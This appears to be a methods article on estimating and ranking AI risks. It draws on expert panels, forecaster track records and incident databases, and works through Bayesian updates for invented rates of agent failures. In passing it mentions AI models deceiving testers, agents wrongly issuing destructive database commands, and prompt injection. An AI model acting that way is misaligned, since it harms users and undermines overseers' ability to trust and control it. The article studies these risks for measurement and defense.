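("Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends it. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to release unsafe systems.)

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The intervals reflect only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't measure how far the experts might be from the truth.

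The ranking also depends on how the analyst summarizes the answers. On the financial part of the scale, each level up to "severe" covers losses about 100 times larger than the level below. Averaging the level numbers therefore works like a geometric mean, which gives little weight to the worst outcomes. Dangerous capabilities and false information are almost tied on mean severity, but the chance of catastrophe is 1.7 times higher for dangerous capabilities. Catastrophes would account for most of the expected loss in dollars. AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, is not in the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about 17%, well above that of false information.

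### Do the 24 estimates fit together?

If the 24 risks were independent, the panel's figures would imply about an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. This takes 18 risks at exactly 10% and six at 5%:

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) = 0.89

Using the five higher values in the table raises the chance to 93%. If the risks overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%.

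The risks clearly overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers makes several other risks more likely. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask for the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. So the figures don't contradict one another, but they barely narrow down the total probability.

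Disagreement among experts can also make the figure calculated by assuming independence too high. Suppose half of a panel gives each of 24 risks a 20% chance, the other half gives each 1%, and everyone considers the risks independent. The first group's answers imply a 99.5% chance of at least one catastrophe and the second group's imply 21%, for an average of 60%. An analyst who first averaged each risk to 10.5% and then combined the averages would get 93%. In the Delphi study, different experts also rated different risks, so perhaps no single expert holds the full set of beliefs being combined. Asking every expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe would resolve most of these problems.

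### What a second panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts forecasting questions to AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In the wave from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%.

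The experts also gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031. That figure appears to be conditional on such an event happening at all. If so, the overall chance by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. This is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP includes any AI-driven event and its death threshold is 20,000 times lower.

Differences in the questions could explain the gap. The Delphi scale includes harms that LEAP leaves out, such as a global loss of privacy. LEAP asks about a single event, while at least some Delphi participants seem to have added up harm over time. One expert on discrimination argued that it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that LEAP would count. LEAP also reports medians, while the Delphi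 figures are means.

LEAP's experts gave far lower probabilities for much larger catastrophes. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That standard is loose for an estimate of around 10%, which would also count as consistent with a forecast of 1%.

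Comparing what each panel considers the most likely source of harm is more useful for a ranking. LEAP's forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The Delphi panel also ranked cyberattacks near the top, as part of a category that includes weapons. But unreliable AI, the Delphi risk closest to infrastructure errors, was not in the Delphi panel's top five. The panels agree on cyberattacks but differ on infrastructure errors, so a team responsible for infrastructure should not take the Delphi order as settled.

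### How accurate have AI forecasters been?

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in a tournament on threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's progress on three benchmarks and its first gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would have put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 500.

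Both groups expected more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual experts failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than the algorithm.

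A later survey asked 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, to predict AI progress during 2025. They were not a vetted panel, and three quarters of them gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that their median forecasts were good on most benchmarks. The median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

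They also did worse outside benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. On three other questions, they forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in cybersecurity, in autonomy, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are weak evidence, but they are closer to the subject of AI risk than a mathematics benchmark is.

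LEAP's members have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026) scored several of the panel's forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a separate survey in December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list around 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article is not a systematic test, but its results agree with those of the 2022 tournament.

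These errors mostly run in the same direction, so averaging more experts would not remove them. An analyst could correct for the bias when estimating how soon AI will have some capability. But the forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks were about right on the economy. Applying the same correction to harm would be a mistake, because harm also depends on defenses, how companies use AI and what attackers want.

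### Could a team weight AI experts by calibration?

Nobody can calculate calibration weights for the Delphi panel from its published answers, because the survey contained no calibration questions. A future survey could add some, but a separate test for each risk would be impractical. The Delphi experts claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average, so ten questions per risk would mean an average of over 80 questions per expert. A shared test of 15 to 20 questions is more realistic, even if it fits some fields better than others. It should come before the first round, while the experts' answers are still independent.

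| Possible calibration question | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How many incidents of a given kind will a database add next quarter? | The answer depends on news coverage and on how fast editors work |
| What will the best AI score on a benchmark be by a set date? | It measures capability, and someone has to test the right models |
| How many vulnerabilities will researchers disclose in AI products? | The count rises when people search harder, and many flaws never lead to harm |
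| How much will cybercrime victims report losing to the FBI? | Many losses go unreported, and the total mixes AI-enabled crime with other crime |
| Will a developer raise its own risk rating for its models? | The developer decides, and can change the categories |

The last weakness has already affected the 2025 survey, which also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion. The company dropped that category during the year, so the question has no answer. Benchmarks have similar problems. The final score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, came from a model that had attempted only five of its seven tasks.

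Cybercrime losses are probably the best of the five for ranking harm, because they are reported in dollars every year. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion for 2025. LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Analysts can't score those two forecasts properly until 2030, when they will know which condition held, so a calibration question should ask for one unconditional range.

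Even a good test might not change the panel's main estimates. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would hardly have changed the average estimate of catastrophe. This doesn't show that the average was right. Calibration weights are more likely to help with quantities close to the test questions, such as next year's fraud losses.

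### Who fills the incident databases

Two of the best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both depend mainly on news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works.

The AIID accepts submissions from the public, and human editors group them into incidents. An incident can be an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. The database had 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors sent in 84% of those submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, so their reading habits partly determine what the database contains.

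AIM has no such contributors. It uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. It had 9,218 incidents, six times as many as the AIID, but the two counts are a poor comparison of harm because AIM treats articles more than four days apart as potentially separate events. A death, the lawsuit that follows and a later magazine feature can become three entries. AIM also includes trend stories that describe no particular incident.

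An event has to pass six filters to reach either database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. Small differences at each filter multiply. If one kind of failure has an 80% chance of passing each filter, 26% of cases reach the database. If another has a 50% chance, only 1.6% do, so the database would contain about 17 times as many cases of the first kind even if both were equally common.

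Incident databases are most likely to capture sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers. They may never include a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country with little press coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI brings in more reports over time, but reporters lose interest in failures as they become routine. According to the paper, the resulting growth in underreporting is probably by far the larger effect.

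*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends stating bounds instead of a single corrected count when reports are missing. Suppose a database has 30 reports of one failure and 10 of another, and between 50% and 95% of each kind go unreported. The true count is then 60 to 600 for the first failure and 20 to 200 for the second. Since the ranges overlap, the database alone can't show which failure is more common.

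### Ten times the reports, but a lower rate

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on a topic that had drawn high public attention. They asked how many US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm involved the AI encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. A search of AIM found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

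In the AIID, the number of matching entries rose from two to 12, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 2025 entries account for nearly all of the increase in harms because they describe whole groups of users or chatbots rather than individual cases.

The team estimated the actual rate from company data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to all US chatbot users gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's tests suggested its models gave undesired responses about 60% of the time until mid-2025 and about 8% by the end of that year. The estimated number of undesired responses therefore rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the share of relevant conversations with an undesired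 response fell from 60% to 33%.

AIM's matches rose almost tenfold, while estimated harm rose 1.7-fold and the rate per conversation fell by nearly half. An analyst relying on the raw count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous to each user.

The company data are weak too. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years and to every company's chatbots, so their estimate of exposure grew only because the number of users did. The 60% figure comes from conversations that OpenAI describes as challenging, and ordinary ones may go better. They give a 59% probability that use rose while the rate fell, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the data can't show a clear trend.

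Trends in incident counts are more reliable than absolute counts because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years. If a database always records 2% of a certain failure, then when its count doubles, the failures have doubled too. The bias doesn't cancel out in a ranking, which compares different failures at the same time, because the database may record 2% of one and 30% of another. Incident databases are therefore more useful for tracking one failure mode over time than for judging which of two is more common.

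Automated labeling adds its own errors. Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model's choices with those of human reviewers on two questions, and the model fell within the range of human disagreement. They call this a sanity check because the sample was too small to prove much. The OWASP classifier had trouble with irrelevant reports, which shows why each new category needs its own check.

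### Comparing the databases with lists of risks

Lambros and Wilson found only weak agreement between an expert ranking and incident data. Other researchers have compared incident databases with lists of risks that developers and companies wrote. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers report for their own models with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and the 869 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025. Such a comparison can reveal that a list omits a kind of harm that has already happened. It can't show how high that harm should rank, because the analyst also needs to know the exposure and the probability that an incident is reported.

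*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 incidents to the risks that companies disclose in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An incident counts as covered if the company's filing disclosed that type of risk. This test is generous because a general sentence about privacy could cover a specific leak, and the paper says that matching the actual text would count fewer incidents as covered. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had links to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

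Some expert rankings can't be tested this way. Among the Delphi panel's top five risks, cyberattacks and false information produce events that someone could count, but power centralization and competitive dynamics develop over years, and no database entry would confirm or refute them. Mengesha and colleagues also could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. The record is therefore very sparse for the risk that the Delphi experts most often named as a top concern.

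To avoid double counting, an analyst who updates the Delphi panel's estimates should use only incidents from after November 2025, when the last round ended.

### What the reporting laws will change

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases like the AIID can only include what someone has made public or chosen to submit. New laws require some companies to report incidents to governments. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 apply only to a handful of frontier developers. The two laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires officials to publish the reports.

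The EU's AI Act is broader, requiring reports of serious incidents from providers and deployers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, and from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. But the reports go to different authorities, nobody has to combine or publish them, and the definition of "serious" excludes many harms. The reports may be more detailed than news stories. A draft of the EU's code of practice committed companies to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, which would help an analyst decide what kind of failure occurred.

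These laws will therefore improve regulators' records much more than public ones. An analyst outside government may see almost no change in 2027, or a jump if some reports leak or lead to public investigations. Such a jump would reflect a higher reporting probability, not a higher failure rate, so the safest approach is to estimate the failure rate separately before and after the law takes effect.

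Regulators could also use their reports to estimate how many incidents the public databases miss. Suppose a regulator has 30 confirmed incidents of one kind, and 15 of them appear in a public database that lists 60 of that kind. The database includes half of the regulator's cases, which suggests that the true total is about 120. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second sample.

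The estimate is right only if incidents in one list are no more likely than others to be in the second. Newsworthy incidents will probably be in both, so the true total is probably higher than 120. Comparing the AIID with AIM would give a less accurate estimate, because both rely on much the same news. A regulator could publish the share of its cases that appear in public databases without revealing any confidential report.

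### Splitting a risk into steps

When a serious failure has never happened, an analyst can split the path to it into steps, as nuclear engineers did with cracks and pipe breaks. Touzet and colleagues argue that a proper risk model needs both a scenario that runs from the source of danger to the final harm and an estimate for each step, and they complain that most published work on AI does only one of these. For example, developers measure what their models can do, such as write malware, but the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

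Here is an invented example. A company wants to know how often an AI agent will destroy a production database for good:

| Step | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly issues a destructive command | 2 per deployment-year | Measured from logs |
| The permission system fails to block it | 5% | Measured in tests |
| No usable backup exists | 10% | Experts' judgment |

Multiplying the three gives 0.01 losses per deployment-year, or one in a hundred years.

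The multiplication is valid only if failures at the last two steps are independent, and they may not be. Suppose one company in five is careless and accounts for all of the failures at both steps. Among careless companies, permissions fail 25% of the time and backups are missing 50% of the time. The averages across all companies are still 5% and 10%, but the overall loss rate is 0.05 per deployment-year, five times what the multiplication gives. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates of AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. The simplest remedy is to ask experts how likely each step is to go wrong given that the earlier ones already have.

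Measuring some steps precisely also can't make up for a poor estimate of another. If the two measured steps are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the experts' step by a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 11. Perfect measurements of the first two would only reduce that to 10. Money for better evidence should therefore go to the step that experts know least about. Mengesha and colleagues reject any expert estimate whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Under that rule, the nuclear analysts could not have used their probability that a crack becomes a large break. The rule may be too strict for a stepwise model, where even a very uncertain estimate can show which step to study next, but such wide uncertainty is a good reason not to publish the product as a single number.

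### Which AI events could serve as precursors?

A useful precursor must be common enough to count, have a known route to the serious event, and keep the same definition from year to year. Failures that a safeguard stops just in time, such as the destructive commands in the example, fit these criteria well. Other examples are successful prompt injections that expose nothing important, confidential data that an agent sends to the wrong colleague, and wrong medical advice that a doctor catches.

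Most near misses never reach the news, so the counts have to come from companies' own logs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* notes that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while medical AI and content moderation have nothing as standardized. The paper describes data from the organizations that use AI as the most direct way to get the missing denominators.

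One company can learn its own precursor rate quickly. With five deployments, the company in the example would expect about ten wrong commands in a year. But it would need other companies' logs to learn how often such commands end in permanent loss. If many companies together recorded 1,000 wrong commands and no lost databases, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance of loss per command. That would be evidence against the 0.5% in the simple model and strong evidence against the 2.5% in the version with careless companies.

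Precursors are less useful as a warning when someone is trying to cause harm, because attackers, unlike cracks in a pipe, change their methods when a defense starts to work. The chance that an injection attempt leads to a serious breach could rise sharply even while the number of attempts stays the same. Better safeguards can also change the number of near misses on record. If a company starts logging blocked commands, it will record many more near misses even though its agents are no more dangerous than before.

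For the risks at the top of the Delphi list, the best available precursors are probably behaviors seen in testing, such as a model's attempts to deceive its testers or help with a weapon. Developers can count these attempts, but the count depends on how hard the testers try to elicit them and how closely the test resembles real use. Too few catastrophes have been observed to estimate how often such behavior would lead to one, so that estimate still has to come from experts.

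## The three methods applied to the same AI failure modes

This worked example applies all three methods to the same inputs to show how much the ranking depends on the method. All the numbers are invented. A team wants to rank three ways its AI agents can fail: data disclosure (an agent leaks confidential data), prompt injection and memory poisoning. Rates are incidents per 1,000 deployment-years.

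| Failure mode | Experts' estimate | Experts' 90% range | Record | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | 2 | 0.1–6.0 | 12 in 2,000 years | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 8 | 2.7–15.5 | 2 in 2,000 years | 1 |
| Memory poisoning | 5 | 1.1–11.1 | 0 in 50 years | 0 |

Each expert estimate is a gamma prior with an equivalent exposure of 500 deployment-years. The team gets this figure by dividing the prior's mean by its variance. For prompt injection, the mean is 8 and the variance is 16, which gives 0.5 thousand deployment-years.

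### The blend and the update give opposite orders

For prompt injection, the 75/25 blend gives 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25. The Bayesian update, with the formula from the pipe-break case, treats the experts' estimate as 4 events in 500 years and adds the record:

(4 + 2) / (500 + 2,000) = 0.0024

or 2.4 per 1,000 deployment-years.

| Failure mode | 75/25 blend | Bayesian update | Experts' weight in the update |
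|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | 3.0 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Prompt injection | 6.25 | 2.4 | 20% |
| Memory poisoning | 3.75 | 4.5 | 91% |

The blend ranks prompt injection first and data disclosure last, and the update does the reverse. Converting the figures to z-scores before blending them, as OWASP did, does not change the blend's order.

In the update, the experts' weight is 500 / (500 + T), where T is the length of the record in deployment-years. This matches the blend's 0.75 only when T is about 167. With 2,000 years of data, the blend gives the experts almost four times the weight they get in the update. With 50 years, it gives them too little. The experts' estimate for memory poisoning implies only 0.25 incidents in 50 years, but the blend cuts that estimate by a quarter because the record is empty, while the update cuts it by 9%.

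### Incidents that nobody records

The update so far assumes that every incident is in the record, which is rarely true for AI. Suppose that only one prompt injection in five gets recorded. If incidents occur at a rate λ and each has the same independent chance r of being recorded, then recorded incidents occur at a rate rλ. Watching for them over T years provides as much information as a complete record of rT years. The 2,000 years therefore shrink to an effective exposure of 400:

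(4 + 2) / (500 + 400) = 0.0067

At 6.7 per 1,000, prompt injection is back in first place, ahead of data disclosure at 5.2 and memory poisoning at 4.5.

Multiplying the two incidents by five and leaving the exposure unchanged gives (4 + 10) / 2,500, or 5.6, which is too low. It also makes the estimate look too certain, because it counts two reports as ten.

The team can work out where the ranking changes without knowing the exact reporting probability. Prompt injection ranks first if fewer than about 33% of its incidents are recorded, second between 33% and 41%, and last above that. If the team can only narrow the figure to between 10% and 50%, the estimate could be anywhere from 8.6 to 4.0, and prompt injection could rank anywhere from first to last.

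The team also has to consider how often the other failure modes are reported. If data disclosures were also recorded only one time in five, the estimate for data disclosure would rise to 14.4, far above the one for prompt injection. But reporting rates are rarely equal across failure modes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzes 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

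For AI agents, the incident count also depends on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gets its largest block of records from one independent research site, and vendors with mature disclosure programs are more visible in the data. None of its counts estimates how common a failure is, according to the paper. A single reporting probability therefore averages over companies and may not suit the team's own customers.

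Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so many AI harms go unreported, a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents. But with lower bounds of 6 for data disclosure and 1 for prompt injection, either could be more common.

### Testing for prior-data conflict

Before accepting an update, the team should check whether the record is plausible under the experts' prior. The same problem, called prior-data conflict, can arise when a drug company combines a new trial with older evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) tells companies to consider this possibility and simulate its effects while designing the trial.

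For a gamma prior with shape a and equivalent exposure b, the probability of recording k incidents in an effective exposure T is

P(k) = C(k + a − 1, k) × [b / (b + T)]^a × [T / (b + T)]^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (Gamma functions replace the factorials when a isn't a whole number.) For prompt injection with full reporting, a is 4 and b / (b + T) is 0.2. The probabilities of zero, one and two incidents are 0.0016, 0.0051 and 0.0102, which add up to 1.7%. With one-in-five reporting, b / (b + T) is 0.556, and the probability of two or fewer is 45%.

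| Failure mode | Result | Probability under the experts' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | 12 or more | 6.9% |
| Prompt injection, all recorded | 2 or fewer | 1.7% |
| Prompt injection, one in five recorded | 2 or fewer | 45% |
| Memory poisoning | 0 | 79% |

The calculation has to use the whole prior, not just its mean. Using only the mean would treat the experts as certain that the rate was 8. Two or fewer incidents would then have a probability of about 2 in 100,000, which is a much stronger conflict than the experts' stated uncertainty justifies.

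The 1.7% also depends on looking only at low counts. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes a more general check by the statisticians Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov, which adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one. Here that includes counts of 31 or more, which raises the figure to 8.7%. With one-in-five reporting, two is the most likely count, so the same check finds no conflict. A team should choose the test and the threshold before it sees the data. If it checks 20 failure modes at a 5% threshold, it should expect about one false alarm.

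A conflict between the experts' prior and the incident record doesn't show which is wrong. The experts may have overestimated prompt injection, most incidents may be missing from the record, or the team may have counted deployments in which the attack was impossible. Two recorded incidents are 18 times as probable with one-in-five reporting as with full reporting. If the team had considered both reporting rates equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would now give one-in-five reporting a 95% probability.

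That 95% depends on the experts being right about prompt injection, so the team can't use it to defend their estimate when the incident record conflicts with it. Without the prior, two incidents are equally consistent with a rare failure that always gets reported and a common one that seldom does. The team has to get evidence about reporting from elsewhere, such as an audit of company logs or a comparison with a regulator's list. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain every conflict in the experts' favor, as happened with the OWASP gaps.

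### If the record holds up

If an audit finds that the record of prompt injections is nearly complete, the experts were probably wrong. With a heavy-tailed or mixture prior, the combined estimate would then move away from theirs faster than it does with a gamma prior, as in the pipe-break case.

A mixture can still respond too little to data if its second part is too narrow. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010), a paper on probabilistic safety assessment, tests a mixture for a pump thought to fail on one start in 1,000. The second part represents a degraded pump that fails on about one start in 100. After ten failures in 50 starts, the mixture put the failure rate at 5.75%, well below the observed 20%. The second part therefore has to cover rates that the experts consider very unlikely.

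In the example, the team could put 90% of the weight on the experts' prior and 10% on a much vaguer prior with the same mean, equivalent to 62.5 deployment-years of data. With full reporting, the record raises the vaguer prior's weight from 10% to 40% and lowers the estimate from 2.4 to 1.9. With one-in-five reporting, that weight falls to 6% and the estimate hardly changes, from 6.7 to 6.6. The mixture has little effect when the experts and the record agree, which is a good reason to use it from the start instead of waiting for a conflict.

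### What calibration weights change

Suppose the experts' estimate of 8 for prompt injection is the average of two experts' estimates, 12 and 4. If the second expert did better on calibration questions and the scoring gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the pooled estimate falls to 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. The table shows how much of the difference between the two pooled estimates remains after updating on incident data, if each estimate is given the same weight as 500 deployment-years of data.

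| Record for prompt injection | Equal weights | Calibration weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 0 in 50 years | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 in 2,000 years, one in five recorded | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 in 2,000 years, all recorded | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 in 20,000 years, all recorded | 1.17 | 1.11 |

With 2,000 years of complete records, the weights change the estimate by 0.5 and leave prompt injection in last place. When only one in five incidents is reported, the weights cut prompt injection's lead over data disclosure from 1.5 to 0.1. Calibration questions are therefore most useful for failure modes with little exposure or poor reporting.

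Treating both pools as worth 500 years is generous. Two equally weighted estimates of 12 and 4 have a variance of 16 from the disagreement alone, so the equal-weight pool would be worth 500 years only if each expert were certain of their estimate. If each expert's own prior is worth 500 years, that pool is worth 250.

Keeping the two priors separate and updating their mixture solves this problem, and the calibration weights then matter even less when the record is long. With full reporting, two incidents are 89 times as probable under the second expert's prior as under the first's. Updating therefore moves nearly all the weight to the second expert, and the estimate is 1.6 with either set of starting weights. With one-in-five reporting, the record barely distinguishes the experts. Equal weights give 6.2 and calibration weights give 5.1, which is just below data disclosure.

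### Old incidents and new systems

Touzet and colleagues call Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because analysts can update their estimates as they evaluate models and observe new behavior. But an ordinary update assumes a constant rate, so the estimate becomes steadily more certain even if the systems behind the early data no longer exist.

AI systems change fast enough that there is good reason to give a three-year-old incident less weight than one from last month. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built an index of AI incidents and an index of AI use from public data. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the incident index grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the use index by about 350%. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, so a rate estimated from 2023 data would have been about five times too high by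 2025. According to the report, the data are noisy and the indices mix very different kinds of incident, so the 80% can't be applied to any one failure mode.

The usual remedy is a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For a Poisson count, this is the same as multiplying the old incidents and the old exposure by that power. Suppose 10 of the 12 data disclosures happened in the first 1,000 deployment-years, before the company replaced its model, and two happened in the 1,000 years since. With the old data at half weight, the estimate is

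(1 + 5 + 2) / (500 + 500 + 1,000) = 0.0040

or 4.0 per 1,000 instead of 5.2. That puts data disclosure behind memory poisoning at 4.5. Dropping the old data altogether would give 2.0.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best power for predicting new data. With one unknown rate, it is

power = 1 / (1 + 2 × N × D)

where N is the length of the old record and D measures how much the old and new systems differ. For Poisson rates, D is λ₀ × ln(λ₀ / λ) − λ₀ + λ, where λ₀ is the old rate and λ the new one. If the rate fell from 10 to 5 per 1,000 deployment-years, D is 0.00193 and the best power for 1,000 old years is 0.21. The estimate for data disclosure is then about 3.0.

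The formula also limits the discounted record to at most 1 / (2D) deployment-years, about 260 here, however much old data the company has. Reznik also shows that using a large record from a very different system at full weight is far worse than using no old data. The result holds for large samples and a vague starting prior, so it is only a rough guide with 12 incidents and an expert prior.

To use the formula, the team has to know how much the rate changed, which is what it is trying to find out. It can ask the experts for an estimate. The FDA suggests that a formal elicitation may help decide how much to borrow from older evidence, and advises companies to choose the method in advance. The experts' answer doesn't have to be precise, because using twice the best power makes predictions only slightly worse.

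*From priors to performance* (2026) compares fixed discounts like this one with methods that adjust to the data, such as a mixture of a prior built from old data and a vague prior. An adjusting method gives some protection if the new system is very different from the old one, but it needs enough new incidents to detect the difference. With two incidents since the change, a fixed discount and a test of two or three alternatives are easier to defend.

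A single discount suits a single change, such as a new model. If the systems change continually, the team can discount everything once a year before adding the new data. Chen, Irie and colleagues use this approach in *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (2016) to track visitors moving around the Fox News website. At each step they multiply both gamma parameters by a discount factor, which widens the distribution without changing its mean. The base factor is normally 0.9 to 0.99, but they drop it to 0.1 when the counts depart sharply from the forecast. They also weaken the discount where there are few visitors, so that a sparse series doesn't lose the little information it has. AI incident records are much sparser than web traffic, so most failure modes would need that adjustment.

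If the team adds 1,000 deployment-years a year and uses a discount factor of 0.5, the record never counts for more than 1,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 2,000 deployment-years. The experts' prior shrinks too, from 500 years to about 63 after three discounts. A team that discounts every year therefore has to consult its experts again from time to time, or it will have little to rely on for failures with no incidents.

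Alternatively, the team can judge old incidents one at a time. *RiskLens* (2026) treats whether a past incident could happen in a new product as a judgment about context, including the product's safeguards. This uses more information than a blanket discount, but it can bias the rate downward. If the team removes nine of the 12 disclosures because it has fixed their causes, but keeps the full 2,000 years of exposure, the estimate falls to 1.6. That estimate covers only the old causes that remain. It omits the new causes that new versions will bring, and the team has removed incidents it could have used to estimate how often those appear.

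### From frequency to expected harm

A budget usually depends on expected harm, so the team has to multiply each rate by an average cost. Suppose the average is $50,000 for a data disclosure, $200,000 for a prompt injection and $100,000 for a case of memory poisoning. Prompt injection now ranks first even if every incident is in the record, with an expected cost of $480 per deployment-year, compared with $455 for memory poisoning and $260 for data disclosure.

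Average costs are much harder to learn from a short record than rates are. Suppose that one disclosure in 200 costs $50 million and the others still average $50,000. The true average is then about $300,000, and data disclosure costs about $1,560 per deployment-year, more than three times as much as prompt injection. But there is a 94% chance that 12 disclosures would include no expensive ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team would need about 600 disclosures, which would take about 115,000 deployment-years.

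It is better to update the rate and the share of severe incidents separately. If the experts' estimate that 1 in 200 incidents is severe is given the same weight as 200 observed incidents, 12 disclosures without a severe one lower it to 1 in 212. The same 12 disclosures raised the estimated rate from 2 to 5.2. Incident data can therefore greatly change the experts' estimate of how often a failure happens while barely changing their estimate of how often it is severe.

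*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the largest losses from AI incidents are growing even as incidents per use decline. Its examples range from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blames false claims in Google's AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few lawsuits can't establish a trend, but they are a reason to be careful with average costs from old incidents, which may be too low. Discounting those incidents makes the average less certain but doesn't raise it.

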